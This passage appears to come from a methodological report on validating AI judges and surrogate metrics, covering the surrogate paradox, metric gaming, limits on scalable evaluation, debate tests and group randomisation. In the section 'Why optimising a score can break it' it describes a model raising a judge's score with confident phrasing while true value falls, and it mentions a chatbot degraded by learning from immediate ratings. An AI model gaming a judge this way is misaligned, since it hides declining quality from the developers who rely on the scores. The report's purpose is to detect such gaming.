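The method requires Prentice's condition and comparability, which means that the same early measures predict the same outcome in both sets of records. Nobody can test these assumptions from the data unless some records contain both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues could check their estimate because they had the complete records and had only set some aside. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) cautions that treatments commonly affect the outcome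 through channels that bypass the surrogate.

A research funder could build an index of this kind from rubric scores, the result of a pilot experiment, and the number of people who download a project's code in its first month. The index would first need old projects with known results, as Wen and colleagues' forecaster did.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves an early measure that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. The drug was approved because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

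This can happen because the treatment also does harm by another route, as GPT Base probably did in the Turkish school.

A hidden common cause can have the same effect. Strong research teams write clearer proposals and get better results, so in old records clarity will predict success. A model that rewrites a weak team's proposal makes it clearer but doesn't make the team stronger. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that estimates based on an early measure will be too high if they ignore such a cause, even when the treatment affects the later result only through that measure.

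The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects items differently. Suppose a model polishes 100 proposals. It raises the scores of 80 by one point each without changing their worth. It lowers the scores of the other 20 by one point each because it removes the unusual idea that made each one valuable. The average score rises by 0.6 points while the average worth falls.

Online platforms have some of the best evidence on how often early and late results conflict, because they run thousands of short experiments and a few long ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change's short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after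 two months 95% of the time.

This is evidence against assuming that early measures usually mislead. But the early measure on these platforms is often the outcome itself over a shorter period, such as a week of visits used to predict six months of visits. A judge's rating of a story measures something different from how many people will still be reading it next year.

Several of the known exceptions also involve quality, which people usually want model judges to assess. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

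### Why optimising a score can break it

Athey and colleagues use online advertisements to illustrate the problem. If a company's past ads were informative, the people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no such interest, so that relationship doesn't hold for it. Measuring time spent on the company's website would help expose the clickbait, which is another reason to use several measures.

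Teams deliberately create new cases of this kind when they optimise a metric, which one workshop participant called "metric gaming". For example, a team might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days to raise activity on day 7.

A small calculation shows why this is easy to miss. Write a judge's score as

S = V + B

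where V is the true value of a proposal and B is everything else that the judge rewards. Suppose that V and B vary independently among human-written proposals, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The correlation between S and V is then 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which would make this an excellent judge.

Now a model trains against the judge. It can raise B with a few confident phrases, which is easier than finding the insight needed to raise V. Suppose every new proposal gains 2 points of B and loses 0.5 points of V. The average score rises by 1.5 and the average value falls by 0.5, but the correlation among the new proposals is still 0.89 because these changes are the same for every proposal.

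A developer who rechecked only whether the judge ranked the new proposals correctly would conclude that nothing was wrong. The damage appears only in a comparison of average outcomes before and after training. (The correlation can disappear too, as it seems to have done for the shopping chatbot that learned from immediate ratings.)

### What picking the top tenth gains

If nobody optimises the score, even a weak judge can help an editor choose among existing work. Suppose that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and the editor takes the 10% of items with the highest scores. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the average gain over choosing at random is

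gain = r × φ(1.2816) / 0.10 ≈ 1.755r

Here 1.2816 is the cut-off for the top tenth of a standard normal distribution, and φ(1.2816), about 0.1755, is the height of the bell curve there. The table applies the formula to three correlations from the citation studies. The last column gives the share of the editor's picks that would really be in the best tenth.

| Score | r | Average gain | Picks in the true top 10% |
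|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, rating papers one at a time | 0.238 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Human reviewers | 0.568 | 1.00 | 37% |
| Jiang's model judge, rating novelty | −0.29 | −0.51 | 3% |
| Choosing at random | 0 | 0 | 10% |

A gain of 0.42 standard deviations may be well worth having from a judge that costs a few cents per paper. A perfect judge would gain 1.755 standard deviations, so even the human reviewers miss much of the possible gain. Ideas that resemble other work score higher on Jiang's outcome measure, so the negative result doesn't mean that an editor should pick the least novel ideas.

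Citation counts are far from normally distributed, since a few papers receive a large share of them. The calculation works better with ranks or logarithms of citations than with raw counts, because the result from raw counts depends heavily on whether the editor's picks include one of those few papers.

Estimating r also requires many outcomes. A researcher needs about 136 items with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.238 at the 5% significance level. Each idea in Si and colleagues' study took about 100 hours to carry out, so 136 ideas would take about 14,000 hours.

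### Refinement against fresh drafts

A fair test of self-refinement must separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the extra computation. Four rounds take nine calls to the model, and the later calls have longer prompts. The main comparison should therefore use the same amount of computation to write new drafts from scratch, then have the model choose the one it rates highest.

A second comparison tests whether the content of the criticism matters. The model rewrites each draft using criticism of a different draft for the same task. It gets the same amount of advice and the same chance to rewrite, but the advice doesn't fit the draft.

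A charity that wants better fundraising letters could prepare four versions for each of many campaigns: an unrevised first draft, a refined letter, the best of several fresh drafts, and a letter rewritten with borrowed criticism. It would send each version to a random quarter of its donors and compare donations after two months. Refinement fails this test if the refined letters raise no more money than the best fresh drafts, because the charity could then do as well without any criticism.

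If the refined letters only match those with borrowed criticism, rewriting may still help, but the model's diagnosis of each draft does not. The charity should also test letters from several rounds. In the essay experiment, human marks for some qualities stopped rising after the first round, so testing only the final version could hide an earlier improvement.

### Judges before and after training

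Researchers must collect a judge's scores before the outcomes occur. They should use work that appeared after the model's training data ends, so that the scores can't come from memory. They should store the exact model and prompt with the scores, and decide in advance how to compare the scores with the results.

The prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In the test with safety researchers, models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question from the prompt, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A researcher who tried several prompts after seeing the outcomes could easily pick one that had succeeded by luck.

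The test should also include close calls, because a judge tested only on clear-cut pairs will look better than it would to an editor choosing among similar submissions. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's confident preferences with the scores of others who had not discussed the proposals with that person. For proposals written for different questions, the others' scores agreed with the researcher's preference 64% of the time when the preferred proposal led by at least one point out of five, and 79% when it led by at least two.

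A judge fails this part of the test if it predicts outcomes no better than a trivial predictor such as a paper's length or topic. The harder part comes once a developer trains a model on the judge's scores. The developer should collect new work from the model at several stages of training and track the outcomes of a random sample from each stage. If the scores keep rising while average outcomes stay flat or fall, the judge is no longer fit for training, even if it did well on the original work.

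### How many real outcomes a judge can save

Real outcomes are expensive, so a developer might want to collect a few and let a judge fill in the rest. The standard way to combine them is

estimate = average judge score on unchecked work + average of (real result − judge score) on checked work

Suppose a judge predicts success for 60% of 10,000 unchecked proposals. Among 100 proposals with known results, it predicted success for 58, but only 40 of the 100 succeeded. The judge overestimated the success rate by 18 percentage points, and subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 42%.

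Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much effort this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the real results, then adding the judge is at best like multiplying the number of real results by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They prove that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. The judge can then at most halve the number of real results needed, however many scores it gives, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 real results still needs at least 500. By the same formula, 100 real results would be worth at most 148 with a correlation of 0.568, and at most 106 with a correlation of 0.238.

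A judge that is usually right can still rank better models lower. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which got 84% of the questions on a general knowledge test right, to mark other models by comparing their answers with its own. They then corrected some of another model's wrong answers to simulate stronger models. GPT-4 ranked these stronger versions lower because a model loses marks when it corrects a mistake it shared with the judge.

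The limit applies to estimating a model's average performance, not to picking the best of several drafts. Larger savings may still be possible if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if there are enough past results to train a specialised judge. Wen and colleagues' forecaster may be an example of the second case.

### Debate at equal cost

A test of multi-agent debate should compare it with a single model given the same token budget. A single model could write about thirty separate reports on a paper and merge their best comments into one report with the tokens that Havranek and Irsova's more expensive tool used. On questions with fixed answers, a majority vote can replace the merging.

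The authors' preferences are a useful first measure, but the results of later replications would be a better one. Researchers could collect reports on papers that other teams are about to replicate, then count how many of the problems found in the replications each report had mentioned. All the reports should have the same number of comments, so that none scores higher just by listing more problems. Debate fails this test if its reports mention no more of the problems than the merged reports do.

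Tests of adversarial debate should compare a judge that sees only the work, a judge that also reads one critique, and a judge that reads the full exchange. Each should have the same total budget, so the judge working alone gets more time. Some critiques should be deliberately wrong, because otherwise a judge that just follows the critic will score well whenever the critic is competent.

The judge should give probabilities, which researchers can score later. If p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is (p − o)². For example, a judge might give a 70% probability that the classifier for dishonest answers will fail on new kinds of question. Its penalty is then 0.09 if the classifier fails and 0.49 if it works. If a debate moves the judge to 95%, the penalties become 0.0025 and about 0.90. Debate fails if it raises the average penalty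 over many such claims, because the judge has then become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Whole groups for work that depends on other work

None of these tests can measure emergent value, the value a collection has beyond that of its individual items, because they compare only the items. If half of a magazine's writers use AI, all the stories still appear in the same magazine, so comparing the two halves can't show how AI affects the magazine as a whole.

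The remedy is to assign whole groups at random. Suppose 20 magazines have 50 writers each. At ten of the magazines, chosen at random, editors select stories by a model's scores, and at the other ten they select as before. After two years, researchers compare how many subscribers have renewed. They have 20 observations rather than 1,000, so only a large difference would be clear. Earle and colleagues used a small version of this design when they rebuilt Picbreeder, with six separate collections for each way of choosing images.

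A judge fails this test if its magazines keep no more readers even though their stories individually score higher. A funder could run the same test on research groups by counting how many problems each set of groups solved, or how many of their tools other people used.

To measure what one piece of software contributes, its makers could release it to randomly chosen laboratories a year before the others and compare what the two groups build. Laboratories talk to each other, so some of the benefit would reach those still waiting, and the test would underestimate the software's value.

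### Missing outcomes and moving standards

Most rejected ideas never produce an outcome, so a funder that supports only the highest-scoring proposals can't tell whether it should have supported others. The missing results also make its judge look less accurate, because the judge has already removed the weakest proposals. Under the same assumption of normality, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.568 with true value across all proposals, the correlation is only about 0.27 among the top-scoring tenth.

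Sigerson and colleagues note a related problem at platform companies. Because these companies end obviously bad changes early, they have less evidence on whether early measures predict long-run harm than on whether they predict long-run benefit. In their research program, Foster and colleagues likewise spent more effort on solutions that scored well at first.

A funder can reduce the problem by supporting a few proposals at random. With money for 10 of 100 proposals, it might fund the 8 with the highest scores and 2 drawn at random from the other 92. In the analysis, each of those 2 represents 46 proposals, so the estimate for any one year will be very rough. Combining several years of draws would give a much better estimate. Si and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning ideas for researchers to carry out, regardless of the ideas' early scores.

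An evaluation can also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. A high score brings readers to a paper and money to a project, which helps them succeed. The simplest safeguard is to keep scores secret until the results are in. If a funder has to use the scores, it could show them to a random half of its decision-makers. If the scores predict success only where decision-makers saw them, they are probably causing much of that success.

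Long experiments are also difficult because the treatment changes while they run. A company may update its judge several times during a two-year trial, so the final result reflects the whole series of versions. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for platforms. Keeping one group on the original version would at least show whether that version worked, though few people may still want to use it by the end of the trial.

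Finally, the people whose ratings serve as the outcome measure may change their standards. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper. In a second survey, they rated six new AI ideas and the same published idea, whose average score rose by 0.44 points. The rise is uncertain because its statistical significance depended on how the analysis treated extreme ratings.

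Between the surveys, the experimenters had tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings, and its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its old ones. The gain disappeared after they subtracted each person's change in rating for the published idea (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Studies that use repeated human ratings as an outcome measure should therefore include some unchanged items each time.

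Repeated items can also be used to estimate the highest accuracy a judge could reach. The reliability of the Duke researchers' overall ratings was between 0.59 and 0.74, where 1 means that people repeat their ratings exactly. Even a judge that predicted each researcher's settled opinion perfectly could be expected to have a correlation with a single rating of only about the square root of the reliability, or 0.77 to 0.86.
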